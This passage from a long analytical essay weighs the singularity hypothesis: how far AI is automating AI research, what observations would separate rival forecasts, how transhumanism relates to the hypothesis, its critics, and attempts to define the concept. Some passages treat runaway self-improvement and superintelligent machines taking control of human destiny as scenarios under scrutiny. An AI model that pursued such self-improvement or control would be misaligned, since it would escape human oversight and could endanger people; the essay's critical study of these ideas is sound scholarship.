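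Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had seen earlier doubts proved wrong, and skeptics pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. One student said anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

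When asked what would change their minds, participants suggested AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, writes 10,000 lines of correct code, or works alone for 40 hours. A forecasting researcher objected that the more concrete any such threshold is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion that people worry about. Anthropic can measure the share of work that Claude leads, but a high share does not necessarily mean an explosion. There is no agreed way to recognize a self-sustaining process, which would be an explosion.

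### Observations that would divide the two camps

Even if Claude led 90 percent of Anthropic's research next year, that might not settle the dispute between the AI Futures Project and the defenders of AI as normal technology, because Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that result. The two camps' 2025 joint statement in Asterisk also rules out sudden jumps as a test. The table lists observations that would better distinguish the two views. The entries are inferred from each side's general position, and neither side has formally agreed to these tests.

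| Observation | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research once AI does nearly all of it | Keeps rising steeply | More likely a gradual rise, though a steep one is possible |
| Time from a new ability in the laboratory to its wide use in, say, hospitals | Shrinks quickly as systems improve | Still years or decades |
| Skills that are dangerous to practice, such as driving | Better systems need much less real-world practice | Systems still need long, careful trials |
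| Forecasting elections against trained teams with simple tools | AI wins by a wide margin | No meaningful difference |

Of these, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have begun to measure only the pace of research, which is also where Narayanan and Kapoor have committed themselves least.

### A pace that keeps rising

These measurements supply a usable quantity, the pace of AI progress compared with an earlier period. They don't settle whether growth is hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's equations, or exponential, which Field and colleagues' definition mentions, because METR has measured a single change of pace, which fits either. The mechanism is the software feedback loop from the growth models, and there is now direct evidence that its early stages work.

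The available thresholds measure different things. Solomonoff's milestone G is a hundredfold rise in the capacity of a research community, which would be a break in history by almost any standard. Anthropic's AL5 is full autonomy on a task, and OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an AI researcher that still has a supervisor. A laboratory could reach either of the last two thresholds while its research became only three times as fast and did not speed up further the next year.

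That outcome would also most clearly refute the singularity hypothesis, provided AI systems had done nearly all the research for several years with a steady supply of chips. If the pace kept rising under those conditions, people who expect only ordinary progress would have to explain why.

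## Whether transhumanism makes a claim of its own

Transhumanists are more interested in how people could use technology to exceed their biological limits than in how fast machines improve. Many well-known writers on the singularity are also transhumanists, so critics often treat the two views as one creed and doubt that it adds much to general enthusiasm for technology.

The philosopher Max More first defined transhumanism in its modern sense in 1990. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he quotes a 2003 definition from the movement's FAQ, according to which transhumanism "affirms the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition". This definition combines a factual claim, that such improvement is possible, with a value claim, that it is desirable, and someone could accept either without the other.

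### What the founding texts commit people to

More's Principles of Extropy were the first full statement of a transhumanist philosophy. "Extropy" is a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The 2003 version has seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. These are values and habits of mind, and More explains that they were not meant to specify particular beliefs, technologies or policies.

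*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), the closest thing the movement has to a shared creed, contains even less that could turn out false. Its only forecast is that science and technology will profoundly affect humanity. The rest describes possible scenarios, some wonderful and some disastrous, and calls for research, caution and concern for all sentient beings. The last of its eight points favors giving people "wide personal choice" in using techniques such as life extension and memory aids. It doesn't mention a singularity, a growth curve or a date. It commits its supporters to so little about the future that a religious body, the Mormon Transhumanist Association, has made it one of its two official position documents.

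Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, separates transhumanism from its most dramatic forecasts. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he considers superintelligence, the transfer of human minds to computers ("uploading"), and machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, then writes that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies". It can also rely on embryo screening, prosthetics, drugs for mood and memory, and other techniques that already existed in 2005 or seemed a few decades away.

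### Whether people can exceed their limits

The weak form of the factual claim is true, since vaccines already give people immunity that nobody is born with, but it adds nothing to ordinary optimism. Max More makes the claim even easier to satisfy by counting psychological methods and the design of organizations as "technology".

In an October 1998 email, More (1998) proposed a stronger, "non-normative" definition for people who wanted one without values in it. On this definition, transhumanism is the view that people can overcome human limitations "in the next couple of centuries" by extending their maximum lifespan, augmenting their intelligence, and redesigning themselves physically and psychologically.

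Maximum lifespan can be measured in years, and the longest known is 122, reached by Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997. The world's average life expectancy has risen by about seven years since then. Ordinary medicine can keep raising the average by preventing early deaths, but More's claim requires the maximum to rise too. If nobody has lived much past 122 by 2200, despite serious attempts, that part of the claim will have failed. It therefore has a quantity, a rough threshold, a date and a possible refutation, but it has no growth law, and "any rational means" is too vague to count as a mechanism. The parts about intelligence and psychology have no unit of measurement.

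In his later essay, More doesn't hold transhumanists to this version. He writes that no specific predictions are essential to transhumanism, which "says much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules". He allows only that it depends on "very general expectations about continued technological advance". Those expectations are technological optimism, so the critics are right about the factual side of transhumanism as More now presents it.

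He adds that transhumanists must be optimists, because nobody can believe that radical improvements are possible and desirable while believing that we are doomed. This doesn't follow. A patient can think a cure is possible and desirable, and still expect to die before anyone finds it.

### Whether they should

The value claim does divide people. Bostrom points out that the movement's main opponents, whom he calls bioconservatives, share much of its factual outlook, including the view that there is a realistic prospect of technology substantially transforming the human condition this century. They worry more that the technology might succeed than that it might fail. The bioethicist Leon Kass fears that mastery over human nature would dehumanize people. Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, thinks enhancement could destroy whatever gives all humans equal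 rights. George Annas and two colleagues wanted to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity.

Transhumanists think the line between restoring normal function and exceeding it has little moral importance. People who support medicine need not agree. A doctor might want to cure dementia and still oppose a drug that gives healthy children exceptional memories. Bostrom and Toby Ord defend the transhumanist view with a test for bias towards the status quo. They ask anyone who opposes raising human memory above its present level whether lowering it would be an improvement. Someone who rejects both changes should then explain why the level that evolution happened to produce is the best one. Opponents can sometimes do so, for instance by arguing that people have built their laws and relationships around present abilities.

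The value claim also varies in strength. Baily and colleagues ask that people be free to choose enhancement, which a liberal could accept while thinking most enhancements foolish. Max More calls enhancement desirable. The philosopher Mark Walker argues that people have a duty to improve themselves. Bostrom limits what transhumanists should promote by setting aside "positional" advantages, which help one person only if others lack them. In his example, nobody would gain if everybody grew ten centimeters taller, whereas everybody could benefit from a better immune system.

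The claim that exceeding human limits is good is a value claim, so no observation could refute it. The fifth question, about what observation would refute a claim, therefore doesn't apply. Value claims don't need to be testable, but this means transhumanism can't give the singularity hypothesis the testable content that critics ask for.

### Each without the other

More is a committed transhumanist who doubts that a singularity will be sudden. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses three meanings of the word: a wall that blocks prediction, a runaway of superintelligent machines that leaves people behind, and a "surge" into a posthuman era. More expects only the surge, in which change is rapid but not discontinuous and people may become posthuman in stages. He thinks long life will probably come before superintelligence. His best guess for the date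 is around the middle of this century, with a likely range of 2020 to 2100. He also complains that forecasters ignore economic, political and cultural obstacles, and Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar complaint.

According to Bostrom, some transhumanists think a singularity is likely, while others think AI will probably never bring very sudden and dramatic changes.

Conversely, someone could consistently expect machines to improve themselves explosively and still want to ban genetic enhancement. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, came close to this position in 2000. He took forecasts of very powerful machines seriously, so he wanted people to give up developing certain kinds of AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering.

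The two views are therefore logically independent. Machines could undergo an intelligence explosion without anyone being enhanced, and biologists could double the human lifespan even if AI stalled. Evidence for one view may still bear on the other, since a superintelligent machine might help to cure aging. But METR's finding that Anthropic's AI research has sped up is only weak evidence that enhancement is near, and it is no evidence that enhancement is good.

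### Two singularities with one name

The confusion persists partly because "singularity" covers both subjects. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial superintelligence from one of posthuman superintelligence, in which people amplify their own minds. He blames this ambiguity for endless confusion, including in newspapers. The table shows how the predictions of the two differ.

| | Machines | Enhanced humans |
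|---|---|---|
| What becomes superintelligent | AI systems | People, through biology or links to computers |
| What drives each step | AI systems design better AI systems | Enhanced people develop better enhancements |
| Likely length of a step | Months, to train a new model | Years for a drug or implant; about 25 years for inherited changes |
| Early sign | AI research speeds up as AI does more of it | Healthy enhanced people clearly outperform others at research |

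If each of the 49 gains in Chalmers's hundredfold example took three months, the process would last about 12 years, but if each took a human generation of 25 years, it would last about 1,200 years. A purely genetic singularity would therefore be hard to recognize as an explosion unless each generation brought much larger gains.

Kurzweil avoids this problem by having people merge with machines, so that most of the growth happens in the nonbiological part of the mind. But his version requires everything a machine singularity does, plus a safe and very fast connection to the brain. It is an additional hypothesis that progress in AI alone can't confirm.

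The machine and human scenarios differ clearly in mechanism and speed, but neither guarantees a good or bad outcome. Eden oversimplifies when he calls them diametrically opposed and describes the machine scenario as often dystopian and the human one as usually utopian. More's description of the machine scenario includes happier versions in which the machines raise people to their own level, while Annas fears that enhanced people would enslave or slaughter the rest. Elsewhere in his report, Eden warns that any superintelligence, including a posthuman one, could be lethally indifferent to ordinary people.

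### Inflated promises

Some critics, including Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, find a shared style of thinking in this literature instead of a thesis. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) distinguishes mainstream futurology from "superlative" futurism. He considers mainstream futurology hyperbolic and fixated on technology, and in *Every Futurism Is Retro-Futurism* (Carrico, 2016) he links it with marketing, corporate politics and a militarist history. Superlative futurism, in his account, exaggerates the same promises further, until better medicine becomes immortality and better software becomes a godlike mind.

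In a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, Carrico says he thinks such superlative promises work because they feed the panic or greed that disruptive technology already makes people feel. He says they also turn a complicated political process into a simple drama of transcendence or apocalypse, and he worries that this distorts public decisions about real technologies.

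In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Lincoln Cannon (2009), a Mormon transhumanist, reports a dilemma that Carrico's criticism presents to transhumanists. Carrico suggests that without the exaggeration, transhumanism is only his own politics, a commitment to universal healthcare and pro-choice policies. Cannon agrees that superlative thinking is nonsensical and harmful but denies that transhumanism depends on it.

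Carrico is right that the modest version of the factual claim is true but ordinary, that the dramatic version is unproven, and that it is easy to defend the first while advertising the second. He is less convincing about the value claim. Many people who support universal healthcare and abortion rights oppose genetic enhancement, so transhumanists would still disagree with them even if they dropped every exaggeration. If Carrico's pro-choice politics extends to enhancement, he accepts part of what transhumanists believe.

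He also calls transhumanists "Robot Cultists". A writer in The New Atlantis who otherwise admired one of his attacks thought this label unwise, because most transhumanists care more about biological enhancement than about robots and AI. The same writer added that the cult comparison was mostly wrong.

### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann identified a more specific mistake. An author says that if people could one day control machines by thought alone, this would raise serious questions about responsibility. The author then says we must prepare for those questions now, as if the technology were on its way, though nobody has given any evidence that it is. Nordmann objects that this habit diverts scarce ethical attention from technologies that already exist.

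Long chains of conditions make the mistake worse. If a scenario needs five steps, and each is 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 17 percent chance. A reader who accepts each step as "likely" can easily conclude that the scenario is too.

The Declaration makes a similar jump. Baily and colleagues say that disaster scenarios are possible, then argue that efforts to reduce such risks should be "urgent priorities, and heavily funded", without estimating how probable the disasters are. Bostrom's defense is that even if the chance of a revolutionary technology arriving soon is quite small, its extreme impact would justify serious attention. People insure their houses on the same reasoning, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. A guessed probability, even a tiny one, could justify almost any expense if the supposed impact is extreme enough.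 The defense works when there is independent evidence for the probability and something useful to do in response.

Molecular assemblers illustrate Nordmann's criticism. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Eric Drexler's case for them. Twenty-one years later, nobody has built a general-purpose one. This doesn't show that they are impossible, but ethicists who treated them as imminent would have done better to work on something else. Chalmers, by contrast, keeps his claim explicitly conditional by stating when superintelligence would not arrive. Nordmann's criticism is about how people use conditional arguments, and it doesn't refute one that is carefully stated.

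### The charge of faith

Two of the skeptical chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* compare belief in the singularity with religion. In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, Diane Proudfoot examines the hope of surviving death as a computer program. This hope is easy to criticize because it depends on more than working technology. If engineers ran a perfect copy of your mind on two computers, both copies would remember being you, but they would be two separate minds. Benchmarks can't settle which of them, if either, would be you, because that is a philosophical question. Bostrom acknowledges that transhumanists disagree about it. The intelligence-explosion thesis doesn't require anyone to survive in this way, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

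Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello attack that thesis directly in *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*. They argue that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith, without relying on reason or evidence. They consider momentous events that are unseen and remote in time, mainly Christian miracles, and ask whether belief in them rests on a sound logical argument or on empirical evidence. They find neither for the singularity, but they don't conclude that it won't happen.

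Their criticism was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because METR's measurements provide some empirical evidence for an intelligence explosion. Someone who is certain of one still goes beyond that evidence, but someone who gives it a 20 percent chance and says what would change that estimate is hardly relying on faith.

More answers the charge by saying that transhumanism can serve some of the functions of a religion without faith or anything supernatural. He reports that most transhumanists belong to no religion, and cites a 2005 pilot study in which religious people were less likely to accept transhumanist ideas. Yet in 2002 he himself warned of "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the singularity as salvation that other people will deliver. He had met supporters of life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure aging in time. Kurzweil's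 reply that people might have acquired their longing for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity" is unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects that his views are religious.

A belief's resemblance to religion can't show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The resemblance was a reason to check the theory carefully, but it no longer mattered once astronomers found the faint radiation that a hot, dense early universe would have left behind. More's unhealthy optimists are likewise a reason to check forecasts of immortality within the forecaster's own lifetime.

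Defenders also complain that skeptics choose weak targets. Eden says that critics often attack the plots of films. In a review on the website of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, whose son Ben co-wrote one of the book's chapters, wrote that many skeptics attack straw men. They show that nobody can prove the singularity, he said, but none of the volume's contributors had claimed that anyone could. He thought much of their criticism applied to Kurzweil's popular work. Popular versions are still worth criticizing because they reach far more voters and investors than careful ones, but refuting them doesn't refute Good or Chalmers.

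### A linked set of ideologies

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, gives the best-known account of the people behind these ideas. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, cosmism is a movement for spreading intelligence through the cosmos, Rationalism is an online community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that the far future should be a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share members, funders, a vision of a technological utopia and origins in twentieth-century eugenics. They think this outlook helps explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what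 people can do.

Some of the connections are easy to confirm. Bostrom's history places More, Hanson, Finney and Sandberg in the same circle around the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces a lineage from early transhumanists to an "up wing" politics with growing connections to power.

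People in the same circle don't necessarily agree, however. Hanson organized the 1998 open discussion of Vinge's idea on the Extropians list itself, and participants disagreed about nearly every part of it. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to a similar blurring of positions in two recent books about the human future, rejecting attempts to conflate transhumanism with antihumanism. Critics can also go wrong by judging a proposal by its supporters. Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) describes a critic who listed medical breakthroughs among the technologies that only white men could want, though sick people of every kind presumably want them too.

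Gebru and Torres could reply that their main subject is power. They are trying to explain why companies build general systems instead of narrow ones that engineers can test for a defined purpose, and for that they don't need to show that everyone in the seven movements believes the same proposition. This is fair, and it means their account can be largely right even if the singularity hypothesis is true.

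The history of eugenics does bear on the value claim. Bostrom records that American states forcibly sterilized about 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and that transhumanists condemn such coercion. But choosing without coercion still means ranking people. Julian Savulescu, whom Bostrom cites, argues that parents should choose whichever of their possible children is likely to have the best life. That seems harmless when two embryos differ only in a gene that predisposes to asthma, but it is much less clear who should decide whether a deaf child would have a worse life than a hearing one. Transhumanists need to answer this question because of what they propose, regardless of Huxley's membership in the society.

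### What shared people and money can show

The sociological evidence is most clearly useful where a claim rests on expert opinion. If ten forecasters who agree about superintelligence learned the subject from the same books and one another, they probably share some of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten independent forecasters. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all ten forecasts removes no more error than averaging about two independent ones. The same caution applies to a group of skeptics from one academic field, but not to Ord's equations or Nordhaus's tables, which anybody can check.

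Ideas about the singularity have also influenced what people build. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, got to know Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject. If Gebru and Torres are right that a rich and well-connected movement is determined to build AGI, then one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, a decision not to create superintelligence, is less likely.

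## Attempts at one definition, and the case for dropping the concept

People in the same movement can mean different things by "singularity". In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted the literature into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive |
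| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | The future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can make still cleverer minds, which creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence |

The "event horizon" is Vinge's prediction-horizon thesis. Yudkowsky says that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

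The core claims are compatible, but they don't support each other equally. If technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the intelligence-explosion school has the smarter minds that its loop needs. If the loop works, the accelerating-change school has a reason to expect faster change. Acceleration in general gives much less support to the other two schools, because transport, medicine and farming could all change faster every century without bringing anybody closer to building a mind.

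Accepting the core claims also commits someone to little. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the claim about accelerating change and probably the one about a feedback loop, since they allow for recursive self-improvement. They would resist only the claim that a future different in kind is coming soon.

The strong claims do conflict, though two of the three conflicts are milder than they look. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can make that prediction, because it requires outguessing a smarter mind. But the two claims conflict only about the period after such minds exist. Someone could use the curve to date the first superhuman machine and make no predictions about later years. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his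 thirty-year estimate on the steady improvement of hardware.

Smooth growth curves conflict with a runaway loop in the same way. If machine researchers thought a thousand times as fast as people, and nothing else held them up, they would finish two years of design work in under 18 hours. In Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar takes about eight months to double in 2045. The two accounts can't both be right about a world with such researchers, though their predictions could match for every year before then.

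The conflict between unpredictability and a runaway loop is harder to avoid, because both claims are about the same period. The runaway thesis is a prediction that superhuman minds will improve themselves rapidly until they reach physical limits. On his website, Yudkowsky also argues that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't now want anyone killed. This is a prediction about minds far cleverer than Yudkowsky, and he can't make it if the future is "absolutely unpredictable". The conflict disappears only if the event-horizon school limits its claim to saying that people can't foresee the details, as a beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves.

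So ideas from all three schools can form a consistent story, in which smooth progress leads to superhuman machines, those machines improve themselves explosively, and we can't foresee the details of what follows. But each part needs its own evidence. A chart of computer prices is evidence for the first part but almost none for the others. Yudkowsky complains about people who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste", and the complaint is fair when writers use one school's evidence for another school's conclusion.

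His strong claim about the intelligence explosion is also more exact than Good's. He compares the process to nuclear fission, in which a chain reaction grows if each split nucleus causes more than one further split on average. Each improvement in intelligence likewise has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.99, one initial improvement leads to about 100 in total before the process dies out. At 1.01, the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000. Physicists can apply this sharp threshold to fission because they can count neutrons, but nobody has a rule for counting improvements in intelligence.

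Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings rather than three, although he agreed that the main groups were much the same as Yudkowsky's. One is the moment when progress becomes infinitely fast, and another is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow down. He added that a singularity might be local or global, and might happen on any of four timescales, from that of computers to that of history. This gives 72 combinations, though many of them make no sense.

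### Eden's three components

Amnon Eden thought the careful accounts had a common core. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, he and three co-authors described the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization" before the middle of the century. As Thorstad summarizes their definition, a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

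In 2016 Eden wrote the definition as a formula, "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence". He explained in a footnote that the earlier definition had left out superintelligence because he and his colleagues thought it was implied. He claimed that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share these three features.

The formula is a template that each user has to fill in, and people can do so very differently. The accelerating quantity may be intelligence or anything else that writers on acceleration have plotted. The discontinuity may last a few hours or several decades. The superintelligent beings may be machines or enhanced people. A short version on the book's website, Singularity Hypotheses' *The Technological Singularity* (2016), ends with the words "To be completed".

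Thorstad fills in the template with machine intelligence, sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth, and a discontinuity that comes when machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people have firm control of human destiny. The result is a definite hypothesis, which he then attacks. Another writer could fill in the same template with the price of computing and a thirty-year wave of brain implants, and most of Thorstad's objections to self-improving machines would not apply.

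The plus signs also obscure a disagreement about causes. Kurzweil argues that acceleration eventually produces superintelligence, whereas Good argues that a machine that surpasses people causes the acceleration. If computers stopped getting cheaper, that would be strong evidence against Kurzweil's law, but Good's argument might hold because a machine could still improve its own software. Transpolitica offers a definition that does specify the order, in which the arrival of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" triggers the discontinuity.

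Not all careful accounts fit the formula either. Eden names Hanson among the writers who developed the idea, but Hanson's next growth mode needs only machines as capable as ordinary workers, so it doesn't require superintelligence. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" that involves no acceleration. Suppose all humans score between 100 and 102 on some scale of ability, and machines start at 0 and gain 2 points every year. The machines spend fifty years below the least able person, then overtake everybody within a year. People would experience this as a sudden break, even though the machines improved at a constant rate.

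It is also unclear whether discontinuity is a separate component. Eden explains it partly by saying that IQ tests will become meaningless for minds so far beyond ours. But a test can stop working while intelligence keeps rising smoothly. The standard Wechsler scale stops at 160, so it can't rank the most gifted people, yet there is no historical break at that score. Eden's better reason comes from Sandberg, who said that humans left the other apes behind because of "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination". On this view the discontinuity is a consequence of superintelligence, so the formula has two parts.

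Still, the 2016 definition does exclude ordinary optimism, since people can expect cheaper computers, better medicine and a richer world without believing in minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours. The earlier wording was less successful because it didn't require superintelligence, so someone could name the number of internet users as the quantity and the arrival of online life as the turning point. Eden's footnote is therefore more important than he suggests.

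The definition is also broader than the intelligence-explosion thesis. Someone could predict that computing will keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate and that human programmers will build a superintelligence by hand in 2048, with enormous consequences. This forecast has all three of Eden's components but involves no self-improvement.

### Chaisson's many singularities

The physicist Eric Chaisson is a useful test of the formula because, according to Eden, he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second per unit of mass. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a human brain uses about 14, some 70,000 times as much. He reports that brains, societies and technical devices now have similar values, and regards them as the most complex systems on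 Earth.

In an abstract published by Singularity Hypotheses, Chaisson says plenty of data support accelerating change, but he calls the approaching singularity "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones in physical and biological evolution. In his view, the next leap beyond human beings and their "amazing gadgets" will be one more step in a process that began with the Big Bang.

Eden's description of this position is a little misleading. Chaisson denies that the coming break is special, not that it will happen. His title, *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, suggests that he thinks breaks are common. If the coming one is about as important as the origin of life or the first brains, it will still be far more important than the internet, so his position does not support ordinary technological optimism.

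Transpolitica's definition calls the discontinuity "unprecedented". Chaisson and Transpolitica could agree about every measurement of the same events and would disagree only about how those events compare with the appearance of cells or of animals. To make "discontinuity" testable, a definition therefore has to say what the break should exceed, such as the industrial revolution's effect on output per person. "Unprecedented" would meet this requirement only if somebody explained how to compare the break with its precedents.

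His measure doesn't settle the question either. The graphics card from the discussion of Kurzweil uses about 200 watts per kilogram, some fourteen times as much as a brain, and a hair dryer uses about 3,000. A rise in energy rate density doesn't mean that anything is becoming more intelligent, though the measure may be a good guide to the broad course of cosmic evolution.

### A choice of three bad readings

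Some philosophers think that the concept is beyond repair. In 2023 Melvin Chen, a philosopher in Singapore, published a trilemma in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. He aimed it at "singularitarianism", which he defines as two beliefs: that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon, and that people should act to make sure it benefits humanity, or at least does no harm. Both beliefs use the concept of a technological singularity, and Chen sees three possibilities:

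1. The concept has a literal sense. Then a singularity is a mathematical artifact, which appears in theory but probably never in nature.
2. It has a metaphorical sense. Then the data do not decide in favor of the hypothesis.
3. It has neither, and is nonsense. Then both beliefs are meaningless.

Chen concludes that we have good reason to get rid of the concept altogether.

He illustrates the literal reading with water going down a drain. In a simple formula, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the center, so at the center the speed would be infinite. That infinite speed is an artifact of the formula, but the whirlpool is real, and the formula is useful everywhere else. If the water moves at 10 centimeters per second when it is 10 centimeters from the center, it should move at about a meter per second when it is 1 centimeter away. The calculated speed reaches the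 speed of light only at a distance smaller than a hydrogen atom, and friction makes the formula inaccurate well before that point.

Black holes, another of Chen's examples, illustrate the same point. Many physicists suspect that the infinite density at the center only shows that general relativity is incomplete, but they don't doubt that black holes exist.

Sandberg had answered this objection fourteen years earlier. He worried that the word made people assume the idea involved a mathematical singularity, which they could then dismiss as unphysical. He quotes a paper co-written by the physicist Didier Sornette, in which singularities are idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". He also describes economists who required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite future date and never have been zero at a finite past date. The equation dI/dt = a·I^p,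 where I is knowledge, meets both conditions only if p is exactly 1, because a larger exponent breaks the first and a smaller one breaks the second. Sandberg thinks it unreasonable to demand that a simple model hold for all time. This seems right, since the demand would also rule out growth that gradually slows.

Hardly anyone defends the literal reading. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible, and Vinge and Kurzweil both denied that they meant it. Chen knows this and says his argument requires only that some believers tend to confuse the technological singularity with a literal one. Perhaps they do, but their confusion is not an objection to the hypothesis itself.

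Chalmers is a harder case for Chen. He accepts that physical limits will stop the growth and claims only that speed and intelligence could go far beyond human levels in a short time. Chen calls this position "quasi-literal" and argues that Chalmers must either mean a real singularity, which Chen says will never happen, or be speaking metaphorically and face the objections to the metaphorical reading.

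But growth can literally follow a hyperbolic curve without becoming infinite. The curve from the start of the discussion reaches infinity in year 10, but a quantity could follow it for 9.9 years, grow a hundredfold and then hit a ceiling. Every value up to that point would be finite, and observers could check it. Engineers routinely use laws that hold only within a limited range. For example, the force in a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched too far.

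*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a Princeton center for technology policy, points out that a literal singularity requires machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential. The quasi-literal version requires this only for a while, or not at all if very fast exponential growth is enough. That version therefore avoids the charge of being a mathematical artifact, but it still needs evidence that such growth will occur, which Chen asks for next.

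### Whether the data decide

On the metaphorical reading, technological progress will transform civilization without anything becoming infinite. Chen takes believers to be extrapolating exponential curves, and objects that the same data would fit a logistic curve. He is right that the two curves look alike early on, but this doesn't show which one progress will follow. Chen still calls the hypothesis "probably downright false", relying on a supposed natural law of logistic growth, by which every process of growth eventually levels off.

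Even if there is such a law, the height of the ceiling matters much more than its existence. Suppose that machine ability starts at the human level and initially grows at 10 percent a year. If it grows exponentially, it will reach a hundred times the human level after about 46 years. If it grows logistically towards a ceiling of a million times the human level, it will get there about nine hours later. If the ceiling is only fifty times the human level, it will never get there. A biologist can estimate the ceiling for rabbits in a field from the supply of grass, but nobody knows how to do this for intelligence. So we can't infer whether a singularity will happen from the claim that growth is always logistic.

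Chen also cites the Slowdown Hypothesis, which Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed in 2012. They treat general intelligence as a collection of separate abilities and score a machine from 0 to 1 on each. The machine's distance from full intelligence is the sum of its shortfalls from 1. Suppose researchers know of ten abilities and a machine scores 0.9 on each, so its distance is 1. If they then discover ten more and it scores 0.1 on each, the distance rises to 10. Since each new ability needs its own research and has to work with all the others, progress should slow as we learn more about intelligence.

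The warning about unknown abilities is good and applies to anyone who judges AI by a fixed set of benchmarks. The rest of the argument has aged badly, because it assumes that researchers must work on the abilities roughly one at a time. Developers of language models have improved translation, programming and mathematics together with largely the same training methods. Plebe and Perconti's general conclusion that progress is slowing also fits poorly with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

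A larger gap in this part of the trilemma is that it answers only one argument for the singularity. Chen says it is hard to imagine an equally influential alternative to extrapolating from past acceleration, but Good and Chalmers offer one. Their argument starts from what a machine designer could do and does not depend on Moore's law. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, says his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". Thorstad showed that the proportionality thesis also lacks evidence, but pointing to logistic curves does not show this.

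### Vague, ambiguous or meaningless

If "technological singularity" is nonsense, then "a technological singularity is likely to happen soon" is meaningless. Chen infers that the claim is unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscience, but being meaningless, being unfalsifiable and being pseudoscience are different faults. For example, we understand the claim that there was once life on a planet that has since fallen into a black hole, even though nobody may ever be able to falsify it.

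Vague words still have meanings. There is no exact age at which people become middle-aged, but a six-year-old clearly isn't, wherever we draw the line. "Singularity" also has enough meaning for a prediction of one to be clearly wrong. If AI systems stay at their 2026 level for two hundred years while the economy grows at 2 percent a year, none of the singularities predicted for this century will have happened.

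The main problem with the word "singularity" is ambiguity. It stands for several theses, each more or less vague, and we can resolve the ambiguity by asking speakers which one they mean. Chen himself separates a literal sense from a metaphorical one. He calls the metaphorical version probably false, so he can't consistently call it nonsense as well.

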